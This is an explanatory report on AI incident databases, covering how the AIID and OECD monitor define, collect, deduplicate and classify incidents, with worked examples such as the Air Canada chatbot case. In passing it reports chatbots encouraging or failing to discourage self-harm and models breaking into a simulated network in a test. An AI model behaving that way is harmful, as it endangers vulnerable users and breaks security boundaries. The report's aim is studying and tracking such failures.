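# What AI incident databases show about the types of documented AI harm

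## What counts as an AI incident?

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. A typical entry covers one event, such as a robotaxi collision, a scam call in a cloned voice or a court filing with invented citations, and links to news articles or other documents about it. Developers and regulators can use the entries to learn what has already gone wrong, and researchers sort them to see which kinds of harm recur. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which human editors maintain, and the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which finds its entries automatically in world news.

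AI incident databases are modelled on records kept in aviation and computer security. Aviation authorities have long recorded accidents and lesser mishaps, so that a fault found in one aircraft can lead to repairs in all the others. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, after decades of improvements to safety systems and training. In computer security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) borrows CVE's distinction between an event, such as a server exposing private data, and the weakness that made it possible. Recording the weakness separately lets other operators repair it before it harms them.

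### Who keeps the databases

Until 2020, AI developers had no widely used place to look up earlier failures. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, launched the AI Incident Database (AIID) in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports, according to its *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*. Partnership on AI's launch announcement cited a trading algorithm behind the 2010 market "flash crash", an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a wrongful arrest in 2019 that resulted from facial recognition. The Responsible AI Collaborative now runs the database. Volunteers submit reports, and editors decide how to handle them.

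The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, released a test version of the AIM in autumn 2023. In its announcement, the OECD said the monitor was meant to give policymakers evidence in real time and prepare for a common system of incident reporting across countries. It also conceded that incidents in the media are "only the tip of the iceberg". An OECD expert group develops the monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity.

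A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), is older than both. Charlie Pownall started it in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, and OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry describes it as an independent public-interest resource today. As its name indicates, it covers incidents and controversies involving ordinary algorithms as well as AI.

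### Two definitions

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The database's editors do not rule on whether an allegation is true. A death that a lawsuit blames on a chatbot can therefore qualify before any court has decided the case, and the entry's title will then include a word such as "allegedly" or "reportedly". Besides physical injury, harm includes financial loss, psychological harm, reputational damage, interference with civil liberties and harm to political institutions. Ordinary annoyance does not count, so an outage that leaves thousands of people without a chatbot for an afternoon is excluded unless it leads to something worse.

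The OECD settled its own terms in May 2024. As OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets them out, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four classes of harm:

- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
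- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of those harms but has not yet done so.

The two definitions agree on most cases in which someone has clearly been harmed, but they differ on near misses. Suppose a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade a victim to send money, and a bank employee stops the transfer. The AIID counts this as an incident because harm nearly happened. On a literal reading of the OECD's terms, it is a hazard, unless the victim's fright counts as harm. The AIID's incident count therefore includes some events that the AIM's should leave out, and this alone makes the totals hard to compare.

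The word "alleged" marks a second difference, but a small one in practice. The OECD's wording requires that the system "leads to" harm. However, the OECD does not independently verify the news stories that feed the AIM, so an accusation in the press can become an incident there too.

Neither wording has become a standard. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and adopted their own working definition, which covers both harm events and near misses. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) leaves each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address. It also includes draft tiers above the basic ones: serious incident, serious hazard and AI disaster.

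### Reports, near harms, issues and variants

The AIID distinguishes between incidents and reports. A report is one document, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An incident is the editors' short account of the event, with an ID number, a date and a title. One incident may have a single report or dozens, and a lawsuit or an apology that comes months later normally becomes another report under the existing incident.

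The AIID's editors count an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. They count a robot that thrashes about until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. The incident collection also excludes proofs of concept in which researchers break into an AI system, as long as no real target was in danger.

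Such demonstrations can still enter the database as issues. An issue, the AIID's nearest equivalent to the OECD's hazard, is a risk of harm from an AI system that has not yet occurred or been detected. McGregor and colleagues introduced the category in 2022, after reports that did not fit the incident definition had accumulated in the review queue. At least nine of them concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors knew of no particular Palestinian whom the system had misidentified, so they had no event to record. The system's existence arguably violated rights to privacy and non-discrimination, but human guards might have done similar harm without it. Classifying the reports as an issue let the editors keep them in the database without deciding whether the system had caused harm.

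The checkpoints also illustrate the last term, "variant", which means a distinct event that involves the same system, much the same causes and much the same harm as an incident already on file. If every misidentification came to light, editors would face many nearly identical events. By default, they attach a variant to the existing incident instead of writing up a new one, but they may open a new incident where grouping events would hide different people, places or official responses.

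### How an AI system comes to be "implicated"

The AIID's editors consider an AI system implicated if the specific harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause, and it need not have malfunctioned. However, a connection to an AI project is not enough. For example, if a company gathers employee data for an AI programme and then leaks it through badly set access controls, the editors exclude the case because the AI did not cause the leak.

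Incident 1697 shows how broad the test is. According to its title in the AI Incident Database, a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, reportedly used Flock Safety's licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The entry's only report is the district attorney's announcement that the officer had pleaded guilty. Voice of OC's *Will Costa Mesa Ditch License Plate Surveillance Cameras After Cop Stalking Scandal* (2026) reported that the city has 46 of these cameras. They photograph passing vehicles, read the plates and compare them with police databases.

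AI's role in this case was to read number plates, and nothing in the case suggests that the cameras read them wrongly. The officer did the harm, and much of it, including thousands of calls and messages over nine months, needed no AI. The opening lines of the district attorney's announcement mention "confidential law enforcement databases" but not AI. The case qualifies because of the tracking, which relied on a searchable record of where a car had been. Without automatic plate reading, the officer would have had to find the car some other way. A stricter editor could reasonably call this a police database scandal and leave it out.

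The AIM's scope is similarly broad. OECD's *Police Misuse of Flock AI License Plate Cameras* (2026) classes such searches as an AI incident because the cameras use AI to recognise plates. It covers officers in Georgia and California in a single entry, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Flock Safety* page lists at least ten separate incidents in which officers or deputies allegedly misused the readers. The page also lists at least six incidents in which police stopped or detained drivers after a mistaken or outdated alert. In one of these, incident 1717, police in Toledo, Ohio, stopped a man at gunpoint because a camera had misread his plate, and a police dog bit him. The incidents involving this one product therefore include both misuse of a system that worked as built and failures of the system itself.

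### How large the databases are

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in the AIID in spring 2026, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the AIM. Much of the gap exists because the AIM uses software to scan the news, while the AIID relies on people to submit reports.

The AIID has still grown steadily. It held just over 300 incidents two years after its launch, and more than 750 when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues described their work on it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By November 2026, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify AIID entries, covered about 1,600 of them.

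The usual source for yearly figures is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the AI field. It lists 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. The number had stayed below 100 a year until 2022. The report also shows that monthly incidents in the AIM peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. The yearly AIID totals are not final, because the editors keep adding incidents from earlier years.

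That habit also prevents a firm count for 2026, but the incident IDs give a rough idea of the pace. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives 1361 as the last new ID at the end of January, and by 20 November the numbering had reached 1761. Editors had created about 400 new IDs in under ten months, more than the 362 incidents of 2025. But an ID shows when the editors wrote up an event, which may be years after it happened. Incident 1690, about a Kansas police lieutenant who used Flock cameras to monitor his estranged wife, concerns events of October 2022 but was among the newest entries in September 2026. In his roundup for May to July, when the AIID added 148 IDs, Atherton warned that clusters among them partly reflect what the editors had chosen to research. The number of incidents that took place in 2026 could therefore turn out higher or lower than 400.

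### Why one entry is not one unit of harm

Even a perfect count of incidents would not be a count of harms. These entries all entered the AIID in 2026, and each adds exactly one to the total:

| Incident | What the entry covers | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1695 | An AI note-taking tool added a false claim of drug use to a medical record | One Australian patient |
| 1482 | Scammers imitated a daughter's voice to extort money from her father | $13,000 |
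| 1552 | A driver said that driver assistance was on during a fatal crash in Texas | At least one death |
| 1585 | Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned users over harmless images | More than 8,000 users |
| 1546 | Google's earthquake alerts underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey | Urgent warnings not sent to millions |

The editors have good reason to treat a wave of wrongful bans with one cause as a single incident, since 8,000 separate entries would make other incidents hard to find. For a coordinated campaign, they may keep one entry for the whole operation and another for a single episode within it, if the episode has its own victim, date or consequences. This approach helps readers find cases but makes the entries hard to add up.

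Mengesha and colleagues measured how far the number of AIID entries can differ from the number of conversations they represent. They looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them, and used a language model to estimate how many such conversations each entry represented. For 2024 they found two entries, representing two conversations. For 2025 they found 12 entries, representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. The number of entries therefore grew sixfold, while the estimated number of conversations grew at least 5,000-fold. Nearly all of the increase in conversations came from two entries, one about OpenAI's own statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and one about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Of the other entries, six described individual people and three described safety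 tests.

The AIM, by contrast, overcounted cases. A search of its United States entries for 2025 produced 77 matches on the same subject, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the trend.

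## How does an event get into the databases?

Software apparently decides what becomes an entry in the AIM, since the OECD's published method describes no human review. In the AIID, someone has to submit a source and an editor has to read it, so the database depends on what a few people happen to find.

### How the AIID builds an entry

According to the AI Incident Database (AIID), the people who compiled its early entries searched Google for keywords from links they already had, then read the promising results on the first three pages. They left out hypothetical and academic cases, and cases without real harm.

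Anyone can now submit a source, and the AI Incident Database encourages people to do so even if they are unsure whether an event qualifies. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each, and 934 came from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most submissions are news articles, but some are academic papers, legal filings or social media posts. Most contributors pass on articles about incidents that they happen to come across. Some set up keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to cover news in other languages.

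The number of contributors has grown slowly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* thanked 96 named submitters in 2024. By spring 2026 the number of incidents had nearly doubled, but the number of named contributors had grown by only 27. Incident databases are also short of money. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described them as dependent on volunteers and inconsistent donations.

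A submission contains the source's address, title, author, date and full text. An editor then decides whether it describes an incident. Besides the tests for harm and for AI's role in it, Atherton and McGregor ask editors to confirm that there is a specific event or a traceable series of events, that they can identify an AI system (even if the exact model is unknown) and that at least one source supports the essential facts.

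If a lawyer's AI tool makes up a court case and the lawyer notices it in a private draft, the editors normally treat it as a product error or an issue. It becomes an incident if the lawyer cites the made-up case in a court filing.

Next, the editor searches for an existing entry on the same event, trying names, places, alternative spellings and distinctive phrases. If there is a match, the source is added as another report on that incident. If not, the editor creates a new incident with a title, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the system, its developer, whoever used it and whoever suffered the harm. Editors are not allowed to guess, so if nobody knows which tool a law firm used, they cannot enter OpenAI as the developer just because ChatGPT is popular.

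Matching reports to incidents takes time, because two accounts of one event can look different. In Incident 2, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One headline mentioned 54 workers who needed treatment and another mentioned 24 who went to hospital. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could help. Using 3,805 reports and 815 incidents, they converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each new report, their software ranked the existing incidents by similarity. Adding the body of the report to its headline improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points.

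However, every report in the test data belonged to an incident already on file, so the test did not measure how well software recognises an event that is not yet on file, which editors must also do. Under the October 2026 guide, editors still have to search for themselves.

### Events without clear edges

Some harms are hard to turn into entries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AIID has one entry for this, incident 101. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* explains that it is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care and families faced severe financial burdens. The editors could also have justified a separate entry for each family.

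Repeated failures are also hard to separate into individual incidents. Incident 711 covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Each crash was a separate event, but reports often group such crashes without the technical details needed to tell them apart.

How much a disinformation entry covers depends partly on how journalists reported the story. Incident 585 covers the alleged use of generative AI by Kremlin-linked groups to spread disinformation in Latin America, a long campaign with many pieces of content. Incident 755 covers a single deepfake that targeted Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. That deepfake received enough coverage of its own to support an entry, but reporters often mention other examples only as part of a larger story and leave out the details an editor would need for a separate entry.

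A harm can also be too diffuse to have an identifiable victim. Incident 348 concerns a report that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted an election's legitimacy. It is unclear whether this harmed any individual viewer, but the editors included it as a possible harm to society.

Finally, editors often lack basic facts, such as which model was involved or how many people it affected. Developers usually know more but may not have kept the relevant logs. To decide whether AI caused a harm, an editor also has to judge what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe. Compulsory reporting would provide some of this missing information, but not all of it.

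The editors' research also affects which events get in. Between February and April 2026, when the AIID added 109 incident IDs, Atherton ran concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe. The largest group of new entries was deepfake scams and other consumer fraud, with 22 IDs. Nine of these concerned Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria, and at least seven of the nine dated from 2024 or earlier. If he had concentrated on another region, the AIID would probably have added a different set of entries in those three months.

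### How the AIM builds an entry

The AIM starts with Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". As the OECD describes it, the rest of the process has five steps:

1. The AIM retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition. There are about 1,000 a day.
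2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, this time from its full content, and the most common label wins. If an event enters as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard. If none of the articles qualifies, the AIM drops the event.
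4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and adds details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the AIM selects by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it does not, the AIM creates a new entry.

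The OECD switched to this process from older machine-learning techniques in November 2024 and has been using it to relabel the earlier entries.

The OECD named these three models in September 2025. The December 2026 version of its methodology still names them, even though the monitor now carries news about GPT-6, so the description may be out of date. Each entry in the live list, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, has an automatic explanation of its label. Many of these explanations mention two further categories that the methodology does not list, "complementary information" and "beneficial use". The classification step has therefore probably changed since the OECD described it, and the models may have changed too.

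The methodology also gives two figures for the AIM's output, around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The live list supports the higher figure. It grew from about 18,873 entries on 7 November 2026 to about 19,533 on 1 December, or roughly 28 a day. Some of these could be older events that the OECD added late, but the increase is hard to reconcile with only 10 a day.

### Duplicates and composite stories

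Many duplicates come from a time limit. The AIM adds articles to an event for up to four days, a limit the OECD chose to capture the peak of media coverage. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. Harms often reach the news in stages, such as a death, a lawsuit a few months later and then a settlement. The AIID would normally group all three under one incident, but the AIM can turn them into three entries unless its final comparison step links them.

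That step can also combine separate events. An AIM entry dated 1 December 2026 describes an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations. A second entry with the same date apparently covers the same breach, but combines it with a British test in which GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network. The AIM lists the combined entry under the United Kingdom and labels it an incident. The entry's explanation counts the break-in to the simulated network as actual harm.

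Other entries are composite stories, which describe a trend or a general concern without focusing on a single case. These examples come from the live list in November and December 2026:

| Subject of the entry | AIM label | What the news was about |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and US farmland | Incident | A national trend involving lost land, polluted water and higher energy costs |
| Fake shopping sites in Bulgaria | Incident | A common type of fraud, with 100 to 150 fraud reports a day |
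| Google's AI summaries | Incident | A German publisher's complaint that news sites are losing visitors |
| Global asset prices | Hazard | A former OpenAI researcher's warning of losses of up to $500 trillion |
| *Grand Theft Auto VI* | Hazard | The developer's reported concern that AI could help people make unauthorised PC versions |

The two hazard labels are defensible because the OECD's definition covers anything that could plausibly lead to harm. The three incidents may well describe real harm, but none of them can sensibly be counted as a single event. Most of this list would not qualify as incidents under the AIID's guide, which excludes forecasts and classifies patterns without identifiable cases as issues.

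The AIM's models also apply the definitions loosely. In early November 2026, an autonomous vehicle run by the transport company Grab nearly hit a schoolgirl at a crossing in Singapore before a safety operator intervened. Nobody was hurt, so on a literal reading this was a hazard, but the AIM labelled it an incident because the risk had been "real and direct". The AIM's incident count therefore includes at least some near misses.

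In another case, people in South Korea uncovered masked personal data in the parole records of 507 people, using AI tools and copying and pasting. If copying and pasting was enough, the AI may have made little difference, and an AIID editor would have reason to reject the case. The AIM lists it as an incident dated 1 December 2026, although the data had been exposed for more than a year. Under the AIID's rules, editors should use the date of the harm if they can, and the date of a news article only as a last resort. A researcher who plots AIM entries by date may therefore be plotting the dates of news coverage, which can be much later than the harm.

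Sometimes the parts of an entry do not match. In an entry on Artex, an AI hacking tool, the summary mentions breaches in South Korea's finance sector, but the explanation of the entry's label refers to spoiled food and disrupted blood banks. Readers who want to know what happened have to read the articles.

### From 77 entries to three cases

Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows how much duplicates and composite stories can distort the answer to a specific question. The AIM has no bulk download and exports at most 100 results at a time, so the researchers combined several batches. They limited the search to US incidents that involved chatbots or AI-generated content and resulted in death, injury or psychological harm. They then used a language model to select the entries that matched their question, and inspected the results.

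They also searched the AIID, with these results:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases among them | 1 | 3 |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |

Most of the AIM's matches were reports of actual self-harm, stories about the resulting lawsuits, or general articles about how chatbots respond to people in distress. Someone who relied on the raw results would have concluded that such events had increased almost tenfold in a year, although the number of identifiable cases had risen only from one to three.

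The AIID had about a tenth as many entries as the AIM overall, but it yielded twice as many individual cases for 2025. This comparison is rough because the numbers are small and the researchers filtered the AIM by its automatic labels, so their download would have missed any case labeled with the wrong country or type of harm.

The AIID's matches needed cleaning too, since half of the entries for 2025 (six) were safety tests or composite stories. One composite story was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to AI characters. Most of the six would probably count as issues under the guide that the AIID adopted in October 2026. The AIID's editors therefore also let general stories through, but far fewer of them.

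Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. That is plausible here, since they estimate that there are millions of such conversations. But a lower bound on the total is of little use for judging the trend. AIM entries can increase because more people come to harm, or because journalists write more often about the same people.

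### What each design gains and loses

The AIM's main advantage is its reach. It adds roughly 28 entries a day, whereas the AIID added slightly more than one a day between February and April 2026. It also covers many countries without anyone choosing where to look. On 7 November 2026, for example, it listed a report from Bosnia and Herzegovina about criminals who used fake explicit images to blackmail children. The AIID found many of its Balkan cases only because an editor searched for them, sometimes two years late. The AIM is therefore better for quickly noticing that a new kind of scam has reached a country, and a few duplicates matter little for that purpose.

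The AIID is more useful for studying or counting individual cases, because its editors can revise their decisions. If later evidence casts doubt on whether a video was a deepfake, they can change the entry or remove it from the incident collection. The AIM creates its summary and labels when it first adds an event, often before the facts are settled.

This judgement depends on very few people and their habits. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against favouring English-language and highly publicised events, and advise them to search local outlets and other languages when they can. They also say editors may use AI tools but shouldn't trust automatic summaries. Editors must still open the sources and check the details themselves, which limits how much time the tools can save.

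Both approaches capture few of the harms that never become public. The OECD plans to supplement news articles with open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would make the AIM's sources more like the AIID's. The OECD described these plans in the same words in September 2025 and December 2026.

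## How is a harm given its type?

Once an event is in a database, a person or software sorts it into categories. "Type of harm" can mean four things: who was hurt and how, what went wrong technically, who caused the harm and whether they meant to, or what the news story is about. Researchers have built separate taxonomies for these questions, so one event can correctly have several types.

A dispute over a plane ticket shows how this happens. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Ontario, where his grandmother had just died. According to Business Law Today, an American legal magazine, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could claim a reduced fare for bereaved travellers up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket. Its answer linked to the actual policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Air Canada refused him the refund, and he took the airline to a small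 claims tribunal. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* records that the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and court fees. The tribunal treated the error as negligent misrepresentation and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

The table gives the case's type under five schemes:

| Meaning of "type" | Scheme | Label for the Air Canada case | Origin of the label |
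|---|---|---|---|
| Who was hurt and how | CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | Financial loss | Inferred from CSET's definitions |
| Who was hurt and how | OECD harm types | Economic/property and reputational harm | OECD's language model |
| What went wrong technically | Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | Misinformation generation hazard | Inferred from the list of GMF labels |
| Who caused it and with what intent | MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, after deployment | MIT tracker's language model |
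| A mixture of these | MIT risk domains | False or misleading information | MIT tracker's language model |

The AIID entry has only the MIT labels. The CSET and GMF labels are therefore illustrations, and trained annotators might choose differently.

### Who was hurt, and how

The AIID has never settled on a single scheme for classifying incidents. When the database launched its first taxonomy, McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that it does not offer "one canonical source of truth", because reasonable people can classify an incident differently. The AIID's *List of taxonomies* now contains three, and each one's contributors are responsible for it.

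The first taxonomy came from CSET, which has since replaced it with a second edition. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out four elements that must all be present before CSET counts an AI harm:

- an entity that suffers the harm, such as a person, a company or the natural environment;
- a harm event, in which harm occurred, or a harm issue, in which it nearly did or reasonably could have;
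- a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of an AI system;
- an AI system.

CSET's "issue" is broader than the AIID's, since it includes near misses, which the AIID treats as incidents.

These requirements exclude some events that are in the AIID. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall after staff failed to apply its brakes following a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase found no link between the crash and the train's AI. They also excluded a kidney-function formula that harmed Black patients by understating their risk, because it was a fixed equation and not AI. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give separate counts for all the incidents that CSET annotated and for those that met its definition. In transport and storage, 21 of the 28 annotated incidents met the definition.

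CSET then divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm can be observed and verified by an outsider, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. For the AIID, CSET's annotators record three kinds of intangible harm, which are detrimental content such as misinformation or hate speech, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. The annotators need a specific, potentially identifiable victim to record tangible harm, but for intangible harm they only need to be able to describe the affected group.

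Annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. In one incident, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football match repeatedly mistook an official's bald head for the ball and failed to show the game. Some people would call this only a disappointment, but others might argue that the fans or the official suffered emotional distress, which would make it a harm.

The Air Canada case meets most of CSET's requirements. Moffatt is an identifiable person who lost money. He could have followed the link to the correct policy, but CSET does not require the AI to be the only cause. It is unclear whether the chatbot was an AI system. CSET excludes software that follows fixed rules, and the AIID entry identifies the technology only as "Air Canada website chatbot". Moffatt used it a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots still followed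 scripts. The instructions in the AI Incident Database's *csetv1 annotator 1* allow annotators to answer "maybe" if they cannot tell an AI system from a rule-based one. If the chatbot was scripted, CSET would not count Moffatt's loss as an AI harm.

The OECD also classifies incidents by the harm done. Its 2024 paper on definitions lists seven types. beSpacific, a blog for legal researchers, summarised them as physical, environmental, economic or financial, reputational and psychological harm, harm to the public interest, and harm to human rights. In the AIM, a language model assigns the type.

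OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) has two harm types, "Economic/Property" and "Reputational". The entry's explanation covers the passenger's financial loss but does not mention anyone's reputation. The harmed reputation is probably the airline's, although the entry lists only consumers as affected. A count of reputational harms in the AIM could therefore combine people defamed by deepfakes with companies that damaged their own reputations.

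The OECD has also proposed a standard form that would collect such details directly from whoever reports an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) narrows 88 possible criteria to 29, seven of them mandatory. Details of the harm accounted for 17 of the original 88, more than any other subject.

The AIAAIC repository has a more detailed harm taxonomy, with nine main categories and 69 subcategories. Volunteers refined these by labelling real cases and comparing their answers. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), who describe the taxonomy in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, wanted categories that the general public could understand. They reviewed earlier taxonomies and concluded that these meant different things to different people because their purposes and audiences differed.

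### What went wrong technically

A type based on the technical cause would be the most useful to engineers, but it is also the hardest to establish, because outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the GMF taxonomy, which was developed to help people make informed guesses about the cause. It covers the system's goal (such as translation), the methods the system uses (such as a particular kind of neural network) and the technical causes of the failure.

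Annotators start with what they know and work towards what they have to infer:

1. They identify the system's goal, which is usually clear from the reports.
2. They look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, to see which technologies those systems used.
3. They combine this with their own expertise to decide which technology was probably involved.
4. They infer the likely causes of the failure from the technology, the reports and the earlier cases.

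Each label is either "known", which means almost certain, or "potential", which means probable. Annotators attach the passage that supports the label and can explain their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, just over half of the labels were "potential". If annotators misjudge the first few chatbot failures, later annotators who rely on those cases may repeat the mistake.

For the Air Canada incident, the goal label is clearly "Chatbot". The most natural failure label is "Misinformation Generation Hazard", which is common in the AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *GMF* taxonomy. However, this label describes the chatbot's wrong answer without explaining its cause. A language model may have invented the 90-day rule, or an employee may have entered the wrong policy. These faults need different fixes, and the AIID entry does not show which occurred.

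A list of technical failures also doesn't fit misuse well. If a scammer clones a daughter's voice and fools her father with it, the software has worked. An annotator could still point to missing safeguards, but the scammer is the most important cause.

### Who caused it, and whether they meant to

The MIT causal taxonomy deals with this through three fields, which AI Incident Database's *MIT* defines as follows:

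- Entity: whether the main cause is the AI, a human or something else.
- Intent: whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, an unexpected one, or unclear.
- Timing: whether the risk arose before or after deployment, or at no clearly defined time.

The taxonomy comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects descriptions of AI risks from other documents. Its definitions therefore refer to how a source presents a risk and do not always suit events that have already happened. Timing, for example, hardly distinguishes between incidents. In one version of the data, 958 of 988 incidents were labeled "post-deployment", which is expected because the database draws largely on news about products in use.

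The tracker gave the Air Canada case the labels "AI", "Unintentional" and "Post-deployment". Here "AI" means that the false statement came from the chatbot, not that no person was at fault. The label is therefore compatible with the tribunal's ruling on who must pay, which held the airline responsible and refused to treat the chatbot as a separate entity. If Air Canada's staff had supplied the chatbot with bad information, "Human" would have been just as defensible.

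"Intentional" covers any harm that was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, including bias that a developer deliberately built in, so it does not require malice. Of the same 988 incidents, the classifier labelled 416 as intentional but put only 283 in the domain for malicious actors and misuse.

### The seven risk domains

Most summaries of the AIID by type use MIT's other taxonomy, which divides AI risks into seven domains:

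1. discrimination and toxicity;
2. privacy and security;
3. misinformation;
4. malicious actors and misuse;
5. human-computer interaction, such as unhealthy dependence on a chatbot;
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms;
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations.

The definitions on the AIID's page divide these into 23 subdomains, while the version that MIT tested in June 2026 had 24.

The domains are defined by different criteria. "Malicious actors" depends on someone's intent, "misinformation" on what the system produced and "system failures" on how well it worked, so many events fit more than one. For example, subdomain 3.1 covers AI systems that inadvertently produce or spread false information, and subdomain 7.3 covers those that fail to work reliably. The Air Canada chatbot did both. The classifier assigned the incident to 3.1, but 7.3 would also have been reasonable.

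Some subdomains also cover more than their names suggest. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" (4.3) includes cases of students plagiarising with AI and of people making humiliating or sexual images of others. A large count for 4.3 therefore does not measure financial fraud alone.

None of the seven domains corresponds to death, injury or financial loss. A fatal crash would normally be classed as a system failure, in the same domain as a chatbot that gives a useless answer. The MIT tracker fills this gap by separately rating each incident's severity in several categories of harm, most of them adapted from CSET. Moffatt's loss has no domain of its own, but the tracker can record it under financial loss.

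### What the news story is about

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides reports in the AIM into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each theme's share of coverage over time and finds that some shares are rising, some are falling and others fluctuate.

Such themes are useful for finding out what journalists are paying attention to, but less so for counting harms, partly because they overlap. A fake nude image of a schoolgirl could belong under synthetic media, child safety or privacy. A theme's share of coverage can also fall while the number of reports on it rises, if coverage of other themes grows faster.

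Stories about one event can also have different subjects. Of the AIID's six reports on the Air Canada case, five are about the dispute and the ruling, and the sixth is about insurers that have begun to cover losses from AI errors. A system that sorts articles by subject could reasonably put the sixth under insurance, although the harm to Moffatt was the same.

### How the MIT tracker assigns its labels

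CSET had two people classify each incident independently, and its annotators took a year to classify about 100 incidents by hand. At that rate, the roughly 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker would take 16 years. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) therefore used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to classify them.

As Mylius described it in April 2025, the software calls the model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model reads the raw reports, summarises the incident and identifies the reported harms. It also assigns the domain, the subdomain and the three causal labels. In the second call, it rates the severity of the harm in each category. For this call it receives only structured information about the harms, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings.

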